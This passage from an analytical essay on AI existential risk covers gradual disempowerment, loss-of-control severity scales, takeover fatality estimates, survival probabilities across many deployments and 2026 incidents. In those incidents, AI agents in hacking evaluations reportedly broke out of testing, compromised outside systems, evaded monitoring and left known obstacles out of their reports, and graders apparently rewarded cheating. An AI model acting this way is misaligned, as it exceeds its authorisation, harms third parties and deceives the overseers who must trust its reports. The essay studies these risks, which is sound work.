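Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also describes a slow path, but to a different outcome. She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, and focuses on the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one of them spreads to the others and grows as each failure overloads the systems connected to it. Past a tipping point, even a small disturbance can transform the whole system. She gives surveillance as an example of a problem that reinforces itself. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

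Her worked scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", takes place in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Faked video and tailored propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of global wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one.

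An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts set off a financial crash, which leads to riots. Governments can't mount a joint response, partly because years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe builds gradually, but by her definition it needs a triggering event that "causes unrecoverable collapse". Her diagram of this slow path has dips from which societies partly recover, but the path leads to the same kind of ending as the faster one she compares it with. Someone who accepts her account can therefore still think that humanity will either collapse or survive. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential. That version would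 allow losses of different sizes.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while institutions changed around them and their influence disappeared. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) conflates gradual disempowerment with a gradual path to collapse. It uses Kasirzadeh's definition of gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event, but its flowchart shows AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to live.

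The difference affects what a government should watch for. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that monitor each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Such a network could detect growing fragility, but it might miss gradual disempowerment altogether, because an economy that AIs run well could look stable and rich.

### What people might keep

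A partial loss of control could leave people with comfortable lives but little influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places human influence on a scale from 0, no meaningful say, to 1, a strong one, and treats the chance that a loss becomes permanent as a separate quantity. A country where people's influence has fallen to 0.2 might be a year from recovering it or might never do so. The paper counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. The remaining influence may also be unevenly spread, since an average of 0.2 could mean that everybody has a little or that one person in five has a full say and the others have none.

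People might instead keep full control over a share of resources, as in the settlement in the table above, or lose control of an AI system for a while and then regain it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for losses of this last kind. Published by researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, it rates events by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), and names three degrees.

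| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | A coding AI wipes a company's database after being told to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people finally take the systems offline |
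| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible damage, impossible to contain | Human extinction |

Persistence here measures whether the harm can be contained, not whether anyone can repair the damage. Stix and colleagues compare containment to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. A war that killed a billion people and then ended would count as bounded.

A review of 130 works on AI risk found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Eight of those were bounded, including two engineered pandemics and a large war, and four were extinctions. The review concludes that most writers have bounded losses in mind. The sample is small, though, and it excludes human disempowerment because its nature is too uncertain. The review also acknowledges that the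 cost of extinction is unusually easy to estimate.

The scale is also logarithmic, which makes large differences look small. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold adapted from a United States government risk assessment, and it scores 62 out of 100. The top of the scale is $550 trillion. A score of 90 corresponds to about $18 trillion, or roughly 3 per cent of the maximum, so an event that looks close to extinction on the graph would leave most of the world's wealth intact.

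*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the three degrees as combinations of severity and persistence. Deviation is low on both, bounded loss is severe but not persistent, and strict loss is high on both. These categories leave out losses that are mild but irreversible. Stix and colleagues' graph couldn't show such a loss because they used a single cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Gradual disempowerment might well begin this way, for example with a government that can no longer do without an AI system that does no obvious harm. Stix and colleagues do warn that loss of control can happen gradually and unnoticed, so that nobody can say exactly when it happened.

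### Takeover, deaths and lost value

Forecasters who give a single probability of "doom" combine at least three things: loss of control, deaths and the lost value of the future. Ryan Greenblatt separates them in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), which he describes as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power and asks how many of the people now alive would die. He guesses about half in expectation, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

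| Cause of death | Chance that it causes extinction | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AIs expand industry until the Earth can't support people | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| AIs kill people in order to win or keep power | 5%, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |
| AIs want people dead, or altered against their will | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

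The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds roughly 25 points and brings the total to about 50 per cent.

People might survive because the AIs would have to give up very little to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people only very slightly might accept that loss. He puts the chance of at least such a slight motive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that the motive wouldn't be enough at 20 per cent, so he gives it about a 70 per cent chance of saving people from the expansion. The motive could come from training, or from trade with aliens who care about human survival.

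A reader of the notes accepts most of this reasoning but puts the chance of even a slight motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. At 15 per cent, the 70 per cent figure falls to 12 per cent. The reader argues that if developers came close enough to alignment for an AI to care about people in the right way, they would probably have prevented the takeover too.

Greenblatt doesn't think such disagreements should change people's plans much, because whether 25 or 90 per cent of people died, the survivors would have lost control and the future would probably be much less good. That is reasonable for somebody who cares mainly about the long-term future, but the number of deaths matters more to somebody who cares only about people alive now. If the chance of a takeover is 20 per cent, Greenblatt's figures imply expected deaths of about 10 per cent of humanity, or 800 million people, and a 5 per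 cent chance of extinction. Someone who assumed that every takeover killed everyone would put expected deaths twice as high and the chance of extinction four times as high.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already drawn this distinction in 2023. Commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that billions of deaths from a takeover were "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". This was a rough judgement about an earlier generation of AI, but he considered a takeover likely to be terrible without treating mass death as certain.

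### Does a partial loss stay partial?

The survivors Greenblatt describes would hold almost none of the world's resources. Someone who takes the pass-or-fail view might say that any partial loss of control ends that way, because each loss leaves people with less to defend what they still have.

A simple model shows how this could happen without violence. Suppose people and AIs each hold half of all wealth, and AI wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while human wealth grows by 5 per cent. After 50 years people hold about 9 per cent of the total, and after 100 years less than 1 per cent, even though they are far richer than when they started. Any lasting gap in AI's favour eventually has the same result, though a smaller gap takes longer.

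People could reverse the fall in their share of wealth by taxing half of the AIs' income and keeping the money. AI wealth would then grow by 5 per cent a year, and human wealth would grow faster. This would work as long as people kept the power to tax, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect that power to weaken as the economic balance shifted towards AIs.

People may also lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could happen in steps. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People who no longer make decisions forget how, and then they can't effectively challenge the AI's decisions. The paper presents this as a theory and doesn't measure how strongly each step leads to the next. The process is easiest to stop early, while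 some officials still know how to do the work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out the people who would resist by forming movements, passing laws and refusing to use technologies. In his reading, their accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. The historian Alex Roland compares a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. Predictions also change behaviour, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Widespread fear of disempowerment might therefore produce the opposition that prevents it. Jedlička concludes that a slow decline might branch, reverse or turn into open conflict.

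His history makes resistance likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would work. Strikers and conscripts could refuse to do something that the powerful needed done. If the gradual disempowerment account is right, AI takes away that leverage, so resistance would be much more effective before AI has replaced most workers than afterwards.

Davidson expects people to handle a slow threat better than a sudden one. They can study it as it unfolds, and AIs can help, so he suggests leaving much of the work until later. If everyone were about to lose everything, everyone would have a reason to act. These points are less reassuring if Kasirzadeh is right that a weakened society can cross a tipping point and change abruptly, or if the people who need to act have already lost the skills to do so.

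He also doubts that AIs would stay moderately misaligned for long. During the years of gradual disempowerment, millions of AIs thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people could be working on alignment. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each generation could align the next one better. If they weren't, they would make little progress, and some might sabotage the work. He calls these outcomes "two basins of attraction". Moderate misalignment could therefore lead to a total loss of control or to people regaining control they had lost, though he allows that AI might settle in neither basin.

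Nobody has worked out the point at which stable human influence would turn into a runaway loss of influence. GideonF, a scholar on the MATS training programme, wrote a 2025 post about how people could permanently lose power. One commenter suggested calculating how many AI agents there would have to be, and how much their alignment would have to vary, to reach that point. The answer would presumably also depend on the institutions around the agents.

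In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales assumes that AIs will gain substantial power and asks what people would lose as a result. He argues that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. So AIs could be very influential while people still hold real power, though he doesn't claim that this would last.

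### Which losses would be existential?

The opposite objection is that many of these outcomes aren't existential catastrophes. A bounded loss of control ends, and people who have lost their influence may regain it. Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection to her own account, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is so interconnected that a failure in one region spreads everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could reach every region, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Societies recovered from much of the disruption that COVID-19 caused.

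Applying Greaves's test to a future in which people permanently keep only a share of resources means asking how much value is left. The table assumes that a future under full human control would be worth 100, that the expected value beforehand is also 100, and that extinction would be worth 0.

| People's share of resources | Value of each unit the AIs control, compared with people's | Value left | Existential if α is 50%? | Existential if α is 90%? |
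|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 20 | Yes | No |
| 20% | Half as much | 60 | No | No |
| One billionth | None | About 0 | Yes | Yes |
| One billionth | 70% as much | About 70 | No | No |

In the last row, people have lost nearly everything, yet their loss doesn't count as existential under the test because the AIs do fairly well with what they took. Someone who thinks people's control over their own future matters in itself will reject that result or give the AIs' use of resources a lower value. The test doesn't determine whether that view is right. Bales points out that it also matters who held control before, since a cruel dictator losing power to AIs is quite different from a democracy losing it.

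## Are many deployments many separate tests?

People might keep control of AI through dozens of risky deployments and then lose it in the next one. On the many-events picture, humanity survives only by getting through every one. These events include training runs and safety tests as well as product launches, because an AI system can do harm before any customer uses it.

### Getting through every event

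Let p<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the first event ends in catastrophe, p<sub>2</sub> the probability that the second does if humanity gets through the first, and so on up to event n. Then:

Chance of survival = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − p<sub>n</sub>)

In an invented example, developers make 100 deployments, each with a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. The deployments are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance of surviving all 100 is 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or 90.5 per cent, so the total risk is 9.5 per cent. The table shows two ways to reduce this risk.

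| Change | Total risk | Gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | None |
| Cancel one deployment | 9.4% | 0.09 percentage points |
| Halve the risk of every deployment | 4.9% | 4.6 percentage points |

Cancelling one deployment lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.09 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,100, which saves roughly 7 million lives in expectation if eight billion are at stake. The shared improvement would save about 50 times as many. A person who could certainly stop one deployment should therefore work on the shared improvement instead only if she has more than about a 1 in 50 chance of achieving it.

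One careless developer can add more risk than many careful ones combined. If 100 independent deployments each carry a 0.1 per cent risk, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. If one of them carries a 10 per cent risk instead, the total rises to 18.5 per cent.

Counting the events more finely does not change the total risk. A year-long deployment with a 0.1 per cent risk carries the same total risk as twelve month-long ones with a little over 0.008 per cent each.

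### High risk elsewhere

Suppose instead that humanity faces 50 independent events with a 5 per cent risk each. Its chance of survival is 7.7 per cent. Removing one event entirely raises that to 8.1 per cent, a gain of only 0.4 points. If that event were the only danger, removing it would add 5 points. Preventing one catastrophe helps only if humanity also gets through the other 49 events:

Gain from removing one event = risk of that event × chance of surviving all the others

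Here the gain is 5 per cent of 8.1 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous at every stage should therefore expect a smaller gain from making one stage safe than a more optimistic person would.

By the same formula, each successful reduction in risk makes the others more valuable. Halving the risk of one event while the other 49 stay at 5 per cent adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. If other people have already halved the other 49 risks, it adds 0.7 points. Halving all 50 risks raises the chance of survival from 7.7 to 28 per cent. Some estimates of the value of safety careers assume instead that each new worker adds less than the last.

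The philosopher David Thorstad has made a similar argument about existential risk over many centuries. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he distinguishes period risk, the chance of catastrophe in one century, from cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a longer stretch. If the period risk r is the same in each of N centuries, then:

Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>

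Thorstad thinks that confusing cumulative risk with risk per century makes safety work look far too valuable. For example, Bostrom's claim about a millionth of a percentage point concerns cumulative risk over the billion years that people might live on Earth. If the risk is constant, it must be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent, roughly 100,000 times higher. This seemingly tiny reduction would require an enormous fall in the risk of every century, and people alive today can influence only the nearest ones.

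He also argues that some estimates leave out background risk, the risk from everything a project doesn't address. His example is a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by a hundredth of its level. If that risk is 2 per cent a century, as one of their estimates has it, the spending saves a year of human life for every 12.5 cents.

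When Thorstad recalculates the price with a total existential risk of 20 per cent a century, it rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, the price is $250, more than the roughly $100 he gives for the best global health charities. With a biological risk of 0.5 per cent and a total risk of 1 per cent, the price would be $50 even if the benefit lasted only one century.

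In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the same cut in risk is worth less when the risk is higher, which he thinks will surprise pessimists. If every century is equally valuable and equally dangerous, cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century of human life when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only a two-hundredth of a century when it is 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, even cutting the risk in all centuries by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

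The best escape for pessimists is the hypothesis that humanity is in a time of perils that will soon end. In an earlier working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f if the danger lasts N centuries:

Value = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>safe</sub>

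Here v is the value of one century, r is the risk in each dangerous century and V<sub>safe</sub> is the value of the safe future that follows. The formula's second part, the important one, multiplies the extra chance of surviving this century by the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, as in the example with 50 events. The table applies the formula to cutting a 20 per cent risk by one tenth, assuming the risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century once the danger has passed.

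| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Chance of surviving the others | Value of the cut, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 |
| 2 | 80% | 160 |
| 10 | 13% | 27 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 50 | 0.002% | 0.1 |

The same reasoning applies to dangerous deployments as to dangerous centuries. Someone who expects a few risky generations of AI, followed by well-aligned systems that keep later ones in check, can value safety work today almost as highly as someone who expects a single test, but someone who expects dangerous deployments to continue indefinitely can't. Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

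His argument has less force for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. Most of them will be dead within a century, so risks in later centuries hardly reduce what they gain if this century is safer. Dangerous deployments over the next twenty years would reduce that gain.

Thorstad also points out that lowering cumulative risk requires cooperation between generations that can't bargain with one another. If one generation runs a 1 in 10 risk and the aim is an average of one in a million, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Unlike these generations, AI developers exist at the same time and can make agreements, but a careful company still can't undo the risk that a careless one takes.

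### When each loss is limited

Survival probabilities multiply because one catastrophe ends the series. If the worst that each event can do is cause a limited loss, the expected losses add up instead:

Expected total loss = p<sub>1</sub>L<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>L<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>L<sub>n</sub>

L<sub>1</sub> is the loss if the first event goes wrong, and so on. Suppose that each of 50 deployments has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 25,000 deaths. Making one deployment safe prevents 500 expected deaths, even if every other deployment has a 50 per cent risk. Someone working to prevent limited harms therefore doesn't need to consider whether other people will succeed later.

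This is exactly true only if the losses don't affect one another. One accident might leave a country less able to cope with the next, as in the accounts of weakening institutions. Preventing the first would then be worth more than its share of the sum.

### Deployments that share a flaw

Real deployments are unlikely to be independent. Developers train successive models by similar methods, and several companies may rely on the same safety tests. If all 100 deployments in the first example share a flaw, so that either all of them fail or none does, the total risk is only 0.1 per cent. But nobody knows whether each deployment's risk would stay that low if they shared a flaw.

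Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw exists. If it does, each deployment has a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, and if it doesn't, there is no risk at all. A person looking at one deployment would still see a risk of 0.1 per cent, but the total risk is now about 1 per cent, nearly all of it settled before the first deployment. The value of each kind of safety work changes too:

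- Cancelling one deployment lowers the total risk by only about 3 in 100 million, because if the flaw exists, one of the other 99 will almost certainly cause the catastrophe.
- Halving the danger of each flawed deployment barely helps either, since the chance of getting through 100 of them would still be less than 1 per cent.
- Finding and removing the flaw before the first deployment eliminates the whole risk.

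A hundred deployments are now close to a single test, but an uneventful start is evidence that later deployments are safer. After 20 deployments without a catastrophe, the probability that the flaw exists falls from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If the deployments were independent and their risks known, the first 20 would provide no evidence about the next. The evidence would also be much weaker if an AI system could behave well until it was strong enough to succeed in causing a catastrophe.

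When losses are limited, a shared flaw doesn't change the expected total, but it makes the losses more likely to happen together. If each of 100 deployments has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths whether or not the deployments share a flaw. If they are independent, the chance of more than one such accident is about 0.5 per cent. With a fully shared flaw, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that 100 million people die at about the same time, which would be much harder for the world to recover from.

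### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, repeatedly did things that nobody had authorised. The best-known incident happened in July, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several models' hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

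California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The state alleges that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and about 700 went further, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted roughly two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

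After OpenAI's announcement of the attack on 21 July, Anthropic made a similar discovery about its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed (quoted in Willison, 2026).

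The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real-world harm. The table breaks down the count by model.

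| Model | Test runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs were far from independent. AISI stresses that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" but came mostly from one agent's sustained activity, which also influenced some later runs. But not every model had the same flaw to the same degree. More than half the runs used models other than Mythos 5, and only one of those runs went wrong. The five models that had no runs go wrong may have been safer, or they may have been less capable.

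Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and one of Meta's models hacked another company. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) traces both incidents to tests run by the same outside firm, a start-up called Irregular. Irregular's spokesperson attributed Meta's incident to a test environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several developers, even if they train their models separately.

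Training may be another common cause. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind the July attack had appeared in its research environment in May, and that it blamed a failure of both alignment and security. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who suggests that automated graders failed to notice successful cheating and rewarded it, which made further cheating more likely. If he is right, many agents misbehaved because of one fault in how OpenAI trained them, and correcting the graders would do more good than watching any single agent.

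### Do people learn from early failures?

In the many-events model, people can lower the risk of every later event by learning from a failure, but more capable AI can raise it. The table shows what happens over 100 deployments if the first has a 0.1 per cent risk and the risk then rises or falls by a fixed proportion with each deployment.

| Change in risk from one deployment to the next | Total risk over 100 deployments |
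|---|---|
| Falls by 5% | 2.0% |
| Stays the same | 9.5% |
| Rises by 5% | 93% |

If the risk fell by 5 per cent with each deployment, the total would never exceed about 2 per cent, but a constant risk, however small, would make catastrophe almost certain after enough deployments. Whether developers learn faster than the danger grows therefore matters more than the number of deployments.

The response to the 2026 incidents shows that developers do learn from one another. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, and Anthropic then urged other companies to do the same. Several organisations also stopped work or changed their rules:

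- **AISI** stopped all related tests within an hour of raising the alarm. It now requires its staff to justify giving an AI system internet access, is introducing live monitoring of tests, and is checking past tests for similar behaviour.
- **OpenAI** paused training of its most capable models in September, for the second time since July, as Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, reports. It also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
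- **Disclosure** changed at OpenAI too. On 16 September the company revealed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting them internally, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.
- **Outside evaluators** will get access to OpenAI's unreleased models and internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

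But learning was often slow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from the company's own technical account, that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the July attack. The AISI incident began four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk in such tests, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

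The incidents continued after the September pause began. The latest of the 19 that OpenAI had listed by October took place on 6 October.

The evidence on whether newer models are safer is mixed. Anthropic claims that its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions. OpenAI found that its newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. It also found GPT-6.2 Astra better than its predecessor at evading one form of monitoring in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses these results and says he thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the challenge to grow and the tests to become more misleading. In the table's terms, he fears that the risk is rising.

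Courts and legislators may force changes that companies wouldn't make themselves. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and some members of Congress have proposed mandatory independent audits for the most powerful models. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If so, an order that binds only OpenAI would leave most of the shared risk in place unless the other laboratories changed their practices too.

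OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the model, such warnings are useful only if the failures people survive resemble the ones they wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones.

### Why the incidents don't give a probability of catastrophe

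Dividing the number of incidents by the number of tests doesn't give a reliable rate for the survival formula, because the results differ enormously between sets of tests. Anthropic found unauthorised access in about 1 run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about 1 run in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, switched off some of their safeguards, and counted a wider range of behaviour. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

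Even the number of incidents is unclear. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, while the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents in October. Parekh, citing Axios, reports that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes by late September. A company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so a rising count may reflect better detection rather than greater danger.

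Testing can also change what the models do. According to GIGAZINE's Japanese summary of its methods, OpenAI acknowledges that failures may appear more or less common than in ordinary use if a model recognises that it is being tested. AISI doesn't know when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed the situation was fictional.

The absence of any existential catastrophe is also weak evidence about the total risk. If Anthropic's 141,006 runs were independent and equally dangerous, the lack of a catastrophe would make a risk above about 1 in 47,000 per run unlikely. But at a risk of 1 in 47,000, a million more runs would almost certainly include a catastrophe. The record so far would be the same if the risk per run were zero.

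Above all, nobody knows how often an incident of this size would grow into an existential catastrophe. Aviation regulators can compare near misses with crashes because both have happened many times. The AI incidents have all been near misses, and most were not close to an existential catastrophe. A model that breaks into a company's database shows that its developers' controls can fail, but an AI could permanently disempower humanity only if it also defeated everyone who then tried to stop it.

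## Does a graded picture remove the inefficacy problem?

Stopping an AI partway through an attempt to seize control may limit the damage without preventing all of it. If losses come in degrees, a safety researcher might hope that each year of her work reduces the loss a little, whatever everyone else does. The table shows whether this holds on three invented loss curves. On each curve, eight billion people die without any safety effort, 10,000 units of effort are enough to save them all, and nobody knows where the thresholds lie.

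| Loss curve | What one more unit might do | Chance that it saves anyone | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single threshold | Save all eight billion people | 0.01% | 800,000 |
| A hundred equal steps | Save 80 million people, 1% of the total | 1% | 800,000 |
| A straight slope | Save 800,000 people, 0.01% of the total | 100% | 800,000 |

One more unit of work saves 800,000 lives in expectation on every curve, so someone who cares only about the expected number of lives has no more reason to work on a graded loss than on a pass-or-fail one. The curves differ in how likely her work is to matter at all. A researcher who contributes 100 units over a career has a 1 per cent chance of reaching the single threshold and about a 63 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the hundred steps. On the straight slope, she is certain to save 80 million people.

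### Wanting to be the one who makes a difference

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Greaves said that anyone who wants to be certain of making a difference shouldn't work on extinction risk, because the chance that any one contribution decides the outcome is tiny. A straight slope, on which every contribution reduces the harm a little, would give that person the certainty they want.

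Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, ask whether a benevolent person, meaning someone who wants the world to be better, should want to make a difference. Many people think instead about the difference they make, which usually leads them to the same acts. But in one example, Jon joins the rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he saves six people and 14 die. If it is mild, he saves two and one dies. If he wanted above all to make a big difference, he would hope for the severe landslide. A researcher who hoped that AI was dangerous because her career would then matter more would be making the same mistake.

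Jon's hope does no harm, because he can't choose the landslide. A problem arises when people dislike risk in the difference they make themselves. Suppose the researcher values her work by the square root of the number of lives it saves, so that saving four times as many people counts only twice as much. One unit's chance of reaching the single threshold is then worth as much to her as saving 80 people for certain. Its chance of reaching one of the hundred steps is worth as much as saving 8,000 for certain, and its effect on the straight slope is worth as much as saving 800,000.

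Greaves and colleagues argue that such a person isn't purely benevolent. She may look cautious, but caution about the fate of the world might well make her keener to prevent a catastrophe. Her caution is about her own record. They show the problem with a coin toss, in which the numbers measure how good the world turns out to be. (The 22 is an illustrative figure. Their argument needs only a number slightly above 20.)

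| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| She chooses A | 20 | 10 |
| She chooses B | 10 | 22 |

Option A adds 10 whichever way the coin lands. Option B adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, so the researcher who values her contribution at its square root chooses A. But the world's total is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 22 under B, so anyone who cared only about the world would choose B.

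The same aversion can also lead a group to a worse outcome. Suppose two people each choose between a safe project, which certainly saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky project, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both people dislike the risk of achieving nothing, they choose the safe projects, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both took the risk, they would certainly save four lives and do no harm. Two AI safety teams could be in this position if they were testing rival theories of how a model might fail and one of the theories had to be right, so that one team would achieve nothing but the other would succeed.

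*Better difference-making views*, a reply on an effective altruism forum, suggests several repairs, one of which is to sort each option's possible results from worst to best before comparing them. In the coin case, doing nothing gives 0 or 10, A gives 10 or 20 and B gives 10 or 22. Compared with doing nothing in that order, A adds 10 and 10 while B adds 10 and 12, so B is better. This repair doesn't make the single threshold more attractive. One unit of effort still improves only one possibility in 10,000, so a person who held the repaired view could still prefer to work on graded losses.

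Greaves and colleagues don't claim that it is always wrong to want to make a difference. They suggest that people who keep this preference after seeing its drawbacks may want their own lives to be meaningful. A researcher may also have a practical reason for this preference, since ten years of work with no visible result could wear her out. If so, she should choose graded work because she would do more of it, not because each unit does more good.

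### If takeover is nearly certain or nearly ruled out

The three curves have the same expected value only because the single threshold is equally likely to lie at any of the 10,000 units. Someone with firmer views about AI takeover could find that the graded picture also changes the expected difference.

Suppose a researcher is 99 per cent sure that no feasible effort will prevent a takeover. She spreads the other 1 per cent evenly over the next 10,000 units of work, so that each is equally likely to be the one that prevents it. Each unit then has a one in a million chance of preventing a takeover. If a takeover would kill half of the world's 8 billion people, as Greenblatt guesses, one unit saves 4,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that one unit of a different kind of work would lower the share of people who die in a takeover from 50 to 49.99 per cent. Because she is almost certain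 that a takeover will happen, that unit saves nearly 800,000 lives in expectation, about 200 times as many.

The reduction of 0.01 percentage points is invented, and nobody knows how much effort it would take to achieve. Work on giving AIs the slight concern for people that Greenblatt discusses might have this kind of effect, unless the only developers who could instill that concern could also prevent the takeover.

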